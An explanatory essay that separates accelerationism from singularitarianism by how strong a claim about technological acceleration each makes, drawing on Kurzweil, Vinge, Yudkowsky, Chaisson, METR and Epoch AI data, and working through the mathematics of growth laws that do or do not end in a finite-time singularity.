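# Accelerationism and singularitarianism: how strong a claim about technological acceleration separates them

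## What the two words mean and what is being compared

Accelerationism and singularitarianism are views about the pace of technological change and where it leads. Both hold that technology advances faster now than it did a century ago because each advance helps to produce the next. Accelerationists expect this process to continue, so that coming decades bring more change than past ones did, but they think people will still be able to live through it, plan for it and to some extent forecast it. Singularitarians expect the process to end in a break, a "technological singularity", after which human affairs no longer resemble anything before it, usually because some minds have become far more intelligent than any human alive today.

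Talk of such a break goes back at least to the 1950s. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled discussing with his colleague John von Neumann how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Eleven days later Mapping Ignorance published a rebuttal, *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). Fanie van Rooyen, in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), reported that two South African experts agreed on the test for a singularity but not on whether the world had met it. By October the economist John Quiggin, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), was putting superhuman AI 20 years away,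 "like fusion power". Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using "singularity" for claims of very different strength.

### Growth rates, doublings and feedback

"Speeding up" is ambiguous, and two measures of growth help clarify it. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases over some period, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. At a steady rate of a few percent a year, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so 2% growth means a doubling every 35 years and 7% a doubling every 10.

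Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 7% a year. It gains 7 units in the first year and almost 14 in the eleventh. Growth is therefore accelerating when measured in units per year, but steady when measured as a percentage. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, and doubling times tend to get shorter.

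Both patterns count as acceleration in ordinary speech, but the second is a much larger claim. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, makes this larger claim in what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg describes it, the methods from one stage of progress help to create the next, which gives exponential growth. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

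Arguments for a singularity usually add a claim about superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human minds in general ability. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The loop can begin long before any machine surpasses everybody at everything, and its effect can be weak or strong, so its existence doesn't show whether an explosion will follow. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026),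 writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether this loop is near and whether developers should slow down to prevent it. He now doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

### Two senses of each label

In *Accelerationism and Acceleration*, a review of books on the subject, the historian David Henkin traces the ambiguity of "accelerationism" to the verb "accelerate," which can mean to speed something up or to gain speed. In the prescriptive sense, an accelerationist wants political actors to speed up a historical process, typically capitalist development, to hasten whatever comes after it. In the descriptive sense, an accelerationist thinks such a process is already speeding up.

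The prescriptive sense has the better-documented history. Henkin finds the noun in Roger Zelazny's fantasy novel *Lord of Light* (1967). The critical theorist Benjamin Noys brought it into philosophy in 2010 as a name for a tendency he opposed, and a left-wing "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" brought it into wider use in 2013. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), Noys finds few people on the left who still claim the position. He sees the word surviving among far-right militants who want to speed up violent conflict, and in "effective accelerationism", a movement for the deregulated development of AI.

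Henkin suspects that the two senses have little to do with each other, and he seems right, since many people who believe that life is speeding up are unhappy about it. He also notes that the prescriptive writers mostly take the descriptive claim for granted, although observers in Europe and North America around 1900 had similar grounds for thinking that speed defined their age. From here on, "accelerationist" means someone who holds that change is speeding up and will keep speeding up, without claiming a break in history. "Political accelerationism" means the wish to speed change up.

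Few people at this mild end of the range call themselves accelerationists, and writers more often speak of "accelerating change". Singularitarians use that phrase too. According to Edge's short profile *John Smart*, Smart chaired an Institute for Accelerating Change that aimed to help people manage "continuous accelerating change", and in 1999 he had started a website called SingularityWatch. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the singularity famous, spoke at a 2005 conference called Accelerating Change. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he asked what would follow if computation kept improving exponentially for another few decades. His answer was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, which implies that ordinary exponential growth is enough to reach the threshold.

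"Singularitarian" changed meaning more abruptly. Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian circle of technological optimists, coined it in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky redefined it as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so thinking a singularity probable was no longer enough. In a remark reproduced on the Alignment Forum, he recalled that he had asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it. He also put rough figures on commitment, with 25% for helping when an occasion arises, 50% for looking out for occasions and 80% for planning and creating them.

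The activist sense requires effort but no stronger forecast. Yudkowsky admitted people who expected only a "relatively weak" singularity, such as enormously faster economic growth that ends poverty, and argued that they should act in much the same way as people who expected the whole planet to turn into computers. Someone who expects a total break but does nothing about it is not a singularitarian in this sense. The redefinition did not last long. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an encyclopedia entry, lists several looser uses, including one that covers anyone who predicts a singularity, and Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines the word as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. Below, "singularitarian" has the believer's sense unless "activist" precedes it.

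### Three schools that agree only in their mild forms

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded, Yudkowsky divided believers in the singularity into three schools and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of *Accelerating Change* is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, and that people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will underestimate how much will change. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil, Smart and, with a question mark, the futurist Alvin Toffler as advocates of Accelerating Change.

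*Event Horizon* is Vinge's school. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, but that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, through either AI or brains connected to computers. This will make the future different in kind from the past. The strong version adds that predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart, just as predicting a chess computer's moves requires playing at its level. On this version, everything after the first smarter-than-human mind is absolutely unpredictable.

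The *Intelligence Explosion* school, which Yudkowsky assigns to Good and himself, centers on a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology improves intelligence, the improved minds can make the next round of improvements. In Yudkowsky's strong version, the loop goes "FOOM", his word for a runaway process like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress moves at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

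Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If technological progress speeds up further progress, a technology that improves intelligence is likely to arrive sooner than intuition suggests. That technology would create new kinds of minds, which would presumably speed up progress further.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. Under the strong Event Horizon claim, the forecaster can't know this, because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. Under the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, the forecast is wrong, because smarter designers working at electronic speed will make progress far faster than the human engineers who set the trend. These two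 strong claims also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because predicting that the loop will run away to superintelligence at a certain kind of speed already means predicting something about the world after smarter minds arrive.

The conflict is real but limited to claims about what happens after the first smarter-than-human machine. A forecaster who extrapolates smoothly up to that point and then stops contradicts nobody. Kurzweil's dating of the singularity to around 2045 is also consistent in itself, but confident descriptions of what follows that date are not.

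Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found that the main ones fall into roughly the same three groups. A few of the others help explain why people misunderstand each other. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis and an old Extropian FAQ use the word for the inflexion point of a growth curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration, so someone who expects technology to slow down can also expect a "singularity". Another meaning is progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg found that few people, if any, think this plausible, but critics often assume everyone means it and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. In a 1983 *Omni* article, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives as its earliest citation, Vinge compares the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" because nobody can see into it.

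### Eden's formula and the case of Eric Chaisson

Amnon Eden co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume in which supporters and critics answered each other's essays. He later concluded, in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Eden uses "acceleration" to mean a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which differs from author to author. Good had intelligence in mind, Kurzweil computations per second per dollar, and others economic output. Eden defines a discontinuity as a turning point in human history that can take anything from a few hours to several decades, so it need not be sudden. Superintelligence means minds, whether machines or enhanced humans, so far beyond ours that a measure such as IQ stops being informative.

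Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the term differently. It also requires a radical discontinuity, but adds that AI must trigger the change, that the change must take perhaps a decade at most, and that its outcomes must be practically impossible to foresee. A transformation that enhanced humans carried out over forty years could satisfy Eden's definition but not this one, because AI would not have triggered it and it would have taken too long. Transpolitica's definition does not require prior acceleration.

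That omission is defensible, because the parts of Eden's formula need not occur together. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows linearly from a very low start. For a long time the machines all look equally stupid, then they pass through the fairly narrow range of human intelligence and exceed it. The model yields superintelligence and a break without any acceleration.

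The opposite case is acceleration without a break. Eden's example is the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who, on Eden's reading, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Eden considers this a powerful argument against singularity hypotheses. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), Chaisson measures a system's complexity by its energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of it per second. Converted into watts per kilogram, his figures are about 0.0002 for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain, 50 for human society and 2,700 for a Boeing 747. When he plots such values against when each kind of system appeared, the curve rises exponentially over some 14 billion years, and the recent stretch for humans and machines together rises faster than exponentially.

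Like a singularitarian, he writes that a technological singularity "is indeed near", but he uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, including the origins of life, multicellular organisms and language. He sees no reason to think the coming one will matter more than those did.

Eden's summary needs two corrections. First, Chaisson expects new forms of complexity to supplant humanity as the most complex system known, but he expressly declines to call machines smarter than people. A laptop in his data has a higher energy rate density than a brain, which he takes as a sign of complexity, not intelligence. He also leaves open whether humans will merge with machines, lose out to them or live alongside them, because he cannot tell from his data. Second, he accepts that large transitions happen and denies only that this one is unique. He therefore accepts a discontinuity in the sense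 of any change of regime, but not in the sense of the one great break in human history. Von Neumann's phrase about human affairs being unable to continue suggests the stronger sense, and by that standard Chaisson is an accelerationist who uses the singularitarians' word.

Modis, replying to Chaisson in the same volume, doubts even the acceleration. He objects to a measure by which a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. He also sees the recent data levelling off, and argues that the exponential trends are the early parts of S-curves, which rise steeply, pass a midpoint and flatten. He thinks society is already past its midpoint. Chaisson concedes that humans and machines might each be slowing when taken separately, but not together.

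### Five positions in order of strength

The range is therefore wider at both ends than the two labels suggest. The steady-exponential row is the hardest to match to a particular thinker. Kurzweil does not fit, because in his account the growth rate itself rises, and Smart fits only as a representative of the school in which Yudkowsky placed him. The philosopher Max More proposed "surge" as an alternative to "singularity". Transpolitica's limit of about a decade also allows much faster change, so it marks the outer edge of what some singularitarians accept as gradual.

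| Position | Claim | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Today's acceleration is the early part of an S-curve that is already flattening. | Theodore Modis |
| Steady exponential | Change continues along smooth curves at a roughly constant percentage rate. | John Smart |
| Surge | Change becomes very fast but stays continuous, and the acceleration may be temporary. | Max More |
| Gradual intelligence explosion | AI surpasses humans and transforms the world over a period of years. | Transpolitica |
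| Sudden singularity | Self-improving intelligence runs away to superintelligence at electronic speed. | Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) |

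## Extending measured trends into the future

The mildest argument about acceleration requires no theory of intelligence. A forecaster chooses a quantity with a long enough record, fits a curve to it, and extends the curve to find the year it crosses a level that matters. Suppose a machine's speed doubles every two years, and the forecaster thinks something important happens at a thousand times today's speed. Ten doublings multiply the speed by about a thousand, so the forecast is twenty years. If the important level is a million times today's speed, the forecast is forty years, and if doublings take one year instead of two, either figure halves. The arithmetic is simple, but the forecaster has to use judgement to choose the quantity, curve and level.

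The American historian Henry Adams extended measured trends into the future well before computers existed. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, he noted that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. In his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909), he proposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would lead to an electric phase of about 17 years and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025. The results also depend on the unit of time. Measured in months, the 300-year phase lasts 3,600 months, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years instead of 17.

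Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) presents the same idea without giving a date. Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes, said that people spent 650 of them in caves, and noted that most of the material goods in daily use were developed in the 800th. He worried about whether people could cope with this pace of change, but he did not forecast a break.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

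Kurzweil turned the method into a general law, under which technology helps to build better technology and attracts more money as it improves. He argues that each technology eventually reaches its limits and another then takes over. He traces computing through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written exchange, Kurzweil extends the law to bandwidth, miniaturisation, knowledge of the brain and the size of the economy. He thinks hardly anything can disrupt it. He writes that two world wars did not affect the underlying trends, and that after the Great Depression the economy returned to the level it would have reached without it.

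The exchange includes the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year:

10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, which means about one calculation a day. By 2000 the 6 has grown to 20.4, so the exponent is 9.4. The variable part of the exponent grows by a factor of 3.4 per century, rather than by the same amount every year as in an ordinary exponential, which makes the curve a double exponential. Doubling times keep shrinking, but the curve stays finite at every date.

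| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

To turn the curve into a forecast about minds, Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On the curve, $1,000 buys that capacity late in 2023, and one cent buys it around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 buys the capacity of ten billion brains, his figure for the human race. He says that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, and he is right because the curve is so steep that lowering the estimate a hundredfold makes the first date only about six years earlier.

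Even the rising growth rate makes little difference at first. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, the curve would have reached one brain in about 2027. The gap widens later, with the curve reaching ten billion brains in about 2067 instead of 2049.

### The forecast against the hardware

Nobody could buy that much computing for $1,000 in 2023. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, then the fastest consumer graphics card, went on sale in October 2022 at $1,599. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 83 trillion calculations per second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. That is about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, or roughly 1/200 of the curve's value for 2023. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion. At list prices, $1,000 bought about as much computing in January 2025 as in October 2022, while the curve nearly quintupled over the same period.

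AI programs can work with much less precise numbers, which narrows the gap. Nvidia's most favourable figure for the newer card is about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which still leaves a shortfall of about thirtyfold.

Hardware kept improving exponentially. From Kurzweil's figure for 2000 to the 2025 card, 32-bit calculations per dollar doubled about every 21 months. But under his law, the doubling time should also have shrunk to less than a year by now, and it did not.

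Spending on computation, the other half of his account, has also grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company with that budget can buy computing power equal to a brain's before a $1,000 machine can provide it.

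The missed hardware figure therefore counts against the curve more than against Kurzweil's two famous dates. In 2002 he expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing so well that judges take it for a person, and he had just made a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He put the singularity at around 2045 because biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies would need more time to mature. He kept both dates in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). On the fitted curve, $1,000 in 2045 buys more than a hundred million brains' worth of calculation, but the curve has no special feature in that year, and he based the date on his opinion of how long the consequences would take.

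Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 could still come true. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. If the forecast does come true, it will probably be by a route Kurzweil did not emphasise. He expected scientists to work out the principles of the brain and put them into software. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

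A machine's raw computing power has also proved a poor guide to what it can do. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Yet these cards fall far short of Kurzweil's figure for the computing power of one brain.

### Why an exponential always seems about to take off

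Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the extrapolation itself in his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He wrote that the point at which exponential growth seems to rise to infinity will always be "just about now".

If a quantity doubles every year, a chart of any ten years on an ordinary scale looks nearly flat and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge, because half of the final height comes from the last year. Extending the chart by ten years shrinks the earlier rise into the flat part and adds a new one at the new edge. A chart drawn in 1800 would have had the same shape as one drawn today.

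Kelly also criticized Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which plots the major events of biological and technological history on two logarithmic axes, with time counted back from the present. The events fall along a straight line, which Kurzweil stopped about 30 years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly concluded that the singularity is an illusion that accompanies any exponential trend and is "meaningless" as a forecast.

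In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil conceded that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that talk of infinity is beside the point. By that concession, a plain exponential has no knee, but four years earlier he had told More that exponential growth turns explosive at the "knee of the curve".

But he argued that equal steps on a chart can have very different effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, with far greater consequences.

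He also rejected Drum's extension as "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the chart plots time on a linear scale and the measured value on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that new technologies are available to sustain the growth. He said the countdown chart was meant to show that acceleration had occurred.

Kurzweil is more convincing on this second point, and his reply about thresholds is sound but limited. Chess computers improved fairly smoothly for decades, and one still beat the world champion in a particular year, 1997. Kelly's argument shows that the shape of an exponential doesn't single out any date, but the growing quantity may still cross an important level. Identifying that level takes other evidence, such as an estimate of the brain's computing power, and a reason to think that crossing it changes history. Kurzweil's fitted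 curve also has shrinking doubling times, unlike a plain exponential, so its shape does distinguish one century from another. That would have been a stronger answer to Kelly, but it relies on a pattern of shrinking doubling times that hardware has since stopped following.

### The choice of measure

Whether a forecaster finds acceleration can depend on which quantity they measure. Better technology should raise labour productivity, the value that workers produce per hour. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for businesses outside farming show productivity growth slowing from about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 to about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The doubling time rose from roughly 25 years to 47, over a period in which computers became millions of times cheaper to use.

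The official figures probably miss some benefits, such as free online services, but these omissions would have to be very large, and to have grown a great deal, to turn this slowdown into acceleration. In the 2002 exchange, More offered another explanation for the mismatch. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity rose in the mid-1990s, when firms reorganised their work around the machines. He told Kurzweil that a double exponential might describe new technologies very well without describing "their full implementation and effects".

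The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth within AI. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when it counted memory and the links between chips, and 2.6-fold when it counted only calculations.

Estimates of price declines vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of how fast a given level of AI performance gets cheaper. The estimated annual drop is 3.23-fold on one mathematics test, 24.5-fold on another, and between 10-fold and 1,000-fold for a unit of text at a fixed level of performance.

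Any of these declines is faster than the one in Kurzweil's hardware curve, which has calculations getting about 2.2 times cheaper each year by 2026. Most of the difference comes from better models and software, which his fitted curve does not count. Even so, a cost that falls 10-fold every year is falling at a constant percentage rate, so the decline is very steep but still exponential.

### How long a task AI can finish

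Forecasters today most often extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by giving models a large set of tasks and rating the difficulty of each by how long people need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onward, or roughly 10-fold growth a year.

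The choice of trend changes the dates a great deal. The newsletter Understanding AI put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at tasks of about three hours. Extending the slower trend, it projected month-long tasks (160 hours of work) in 2028. Going from three hours to 160 takes nearly six doublings, which would be complete by spring 2027 if each took 3.5 months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The update's full title adds that capabilities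 are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that few people can spend weeks on a task just to time it, so the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, extrapolating METR's series gave task lengths 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed, and Naam found that the gap was growing. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, which much real work lacks. The METR series is therefore better evidence about the direction of change than about when AI will do a month of somebody's job.

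### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic recent series is OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki published on November 22, 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging this over every token in the test gives the loss, also known as log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would score 0.

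OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, improved by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, predict a slowdown.

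A fairly ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, which would make it improve unusually fast for a while. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that it is the hypothesis other explanations need to improve on.

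The data fit this account well. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the first of the two fitted lines mostly describes a stall. He still thinks the figures should raise confidence that AI progress is accelerating, but he passes on worries that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way and that there is little test data.

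Progress was rapid even in the years when loss stayed flat, because loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, lists this among the measure's limits. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Among open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%.

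In 2026, the mismatch runs the other way. Loss broke sharply from its trend, but Epoch AI's index of benchmark results and METR's own index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's December 5 hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning before an answer. For now, the sevenfold figure describes how fast one company's models got better at predicting code, not a sevenfold speedup in AI as a whole.

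### Whether the rate itself is rising

A trend can become steeper once and then stay straight, or it can keep getting steeper. Only the second is super-exponential, and a few years of data are hardly enough to distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made the most direct attempt to distinguish them. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record for four measures of AI capability, then scored each curve on how well it predicted the following months. The curves included a straight line, two separate straight lines, an exponential and a hyperbola that runs to infinity at a definite date.

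Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine which pattern of growth was correct. The fourth measure, a set of coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers.

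Progress at Anthropic then quickened in late 2025, in what looks like a second acceleration on top of the first. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimated the company's capabilities have since advanced about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI's part in the research.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, contains a strong objection to the idea that AI progress keeps accelerating. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so about a year later. Each company's progress was close to a straight line before and after its speed-up. If the rate had doubled twice for the whole field, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did before, and it isn't. On this reading, both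 companies sped up because they began training reasoning models at large scale, and Anthropic did so later. The data are sparse, but a single speed-up at each company explains them at least as well as continuing acceleration does.

Changing the scale of a measure can also make acceleration appear or disappear. Epoch AI fits trends to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line on its chart means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means double-exponential growth. Neither hours nor their logarithm is the natural scale for intelligence. An hour of task length is a definite unit, but going from one hour to two may require more or less new ability than going from one month to two.

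A time horizon could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening at that moment. If an AI system became as reliable as a skilled person on tasks of every length, no task would be too long for it, and its measured horizon would have no upper limit, although the system might be no more able than a good employee. The curve would go vertical, as people associate with a singularity, but whether human affairs changed beyond recognition would depend on what the system did next, including how much it could speed up the building of its successor.

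## Which growth laws end in a singularity

Epoch AI tried to identify the pattern behind recent AI progress, but several curves remained plausible. These curves differ little over the next few months but enormously over decades. Each curve follows from a growth law, an equation that gives the speed of growth at each level of the growing quantity. Two laws can produce nearly the same curve for years, even if one later reaches infinity at a definite date and the other always stays finite.

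Mathematical treatments of the singularity often start from one family of laws:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, or the ability of an AI system, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how strongly progress feeds back on itself, because doubling A multiplies the speed of growth by 2^r. Doubling A therefore doubles the speed if r is 1, multiplies it by about 2.8 if r is 1.5, and multiplies it by only about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

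Any r above 0 gives acceleration in the everyday sense, since A then rises faster as it gets larger. The percentage growth rate, kA^(r − 1), stays constant when r is 1, rises without limit when r is above 1 and falls towards zero when r is below 1. Claiming only that each decade brings more change than the last therefore requires r above 0, a much weaker condition than the r above 1 required for a runaway process.

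### A worked example

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of r. For r = 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, e^(0.1t), where t is the number of years. For any other r it is

A = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r − 1))

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after t years | (1 + t/20)^2 | e^(t/10) | 1/(1 − t/20)^2 |
| Length of first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
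| Length of second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Length of third doubling | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| A reaches 1,000 | year 612 | year 69 | year 19.4 |
| A reaches 1 million | year 19,980 | year 138 | year 19.98 |

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The doubling times (5.9 + 4.1 + 2.9 + 2.1 and so on) add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. In year 20 the formula divides by zero and the solution ends. This is a finite-time singularity, and the curve that leads to it is a hyperbola. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before. That curve never stops rising, but it takes almost 20,000 years to reach a million, which the r = 1.5 curve reaches about a week before it ends.

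The date of the singularity is 1/(k(r − 1)), so it depends heavily on how far r is above 1. It falls in year 10 if r is 2, year 100 if r is 1.1 and year 1,000 if r is 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through this case in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that the singularity moves later as the exponent approaches 1 but disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. He had been surprised that an exponent as low as 2 produced a singularity.

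Growth therefore ends in a singularity if r = 1.01 but not if r = 1. Yet after a century, when both curves have grown more than 20,000-fold, the r = 1.01 curve is only 1.7 times as high as the exponential. Few measures of technology are accurate enough to reveal a gap that small, so researchers could agree about all the data and still disagree about whether the process ends in a singularity.

### Kurzweil and Moravec on computing power

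In February 1999 Moravec and Ray Kurzweil discussed by email which growth law computing follows, and Kurzweil later repeated the argument in his exchange with Max More. In their models, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. In the simplest versions computers do the research, so W grows at a rate proportional to V. They disagreed about how much computing power a given amount of knowledge produces.

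Kurzweil assumed that computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge, W. Doubling knowledge then doubles computing power, which doubles the rate at which knowledge accumulates. This is the r = 1 law, and both quantities grow exponentially.

Moravec thought this too pessimistic, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) gives the example of an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a result, a computer design that doubles the computation from the same number of gates, and a circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they give an eightfold improvement. If every unit of knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V) by the same factor, then V = exp(W).

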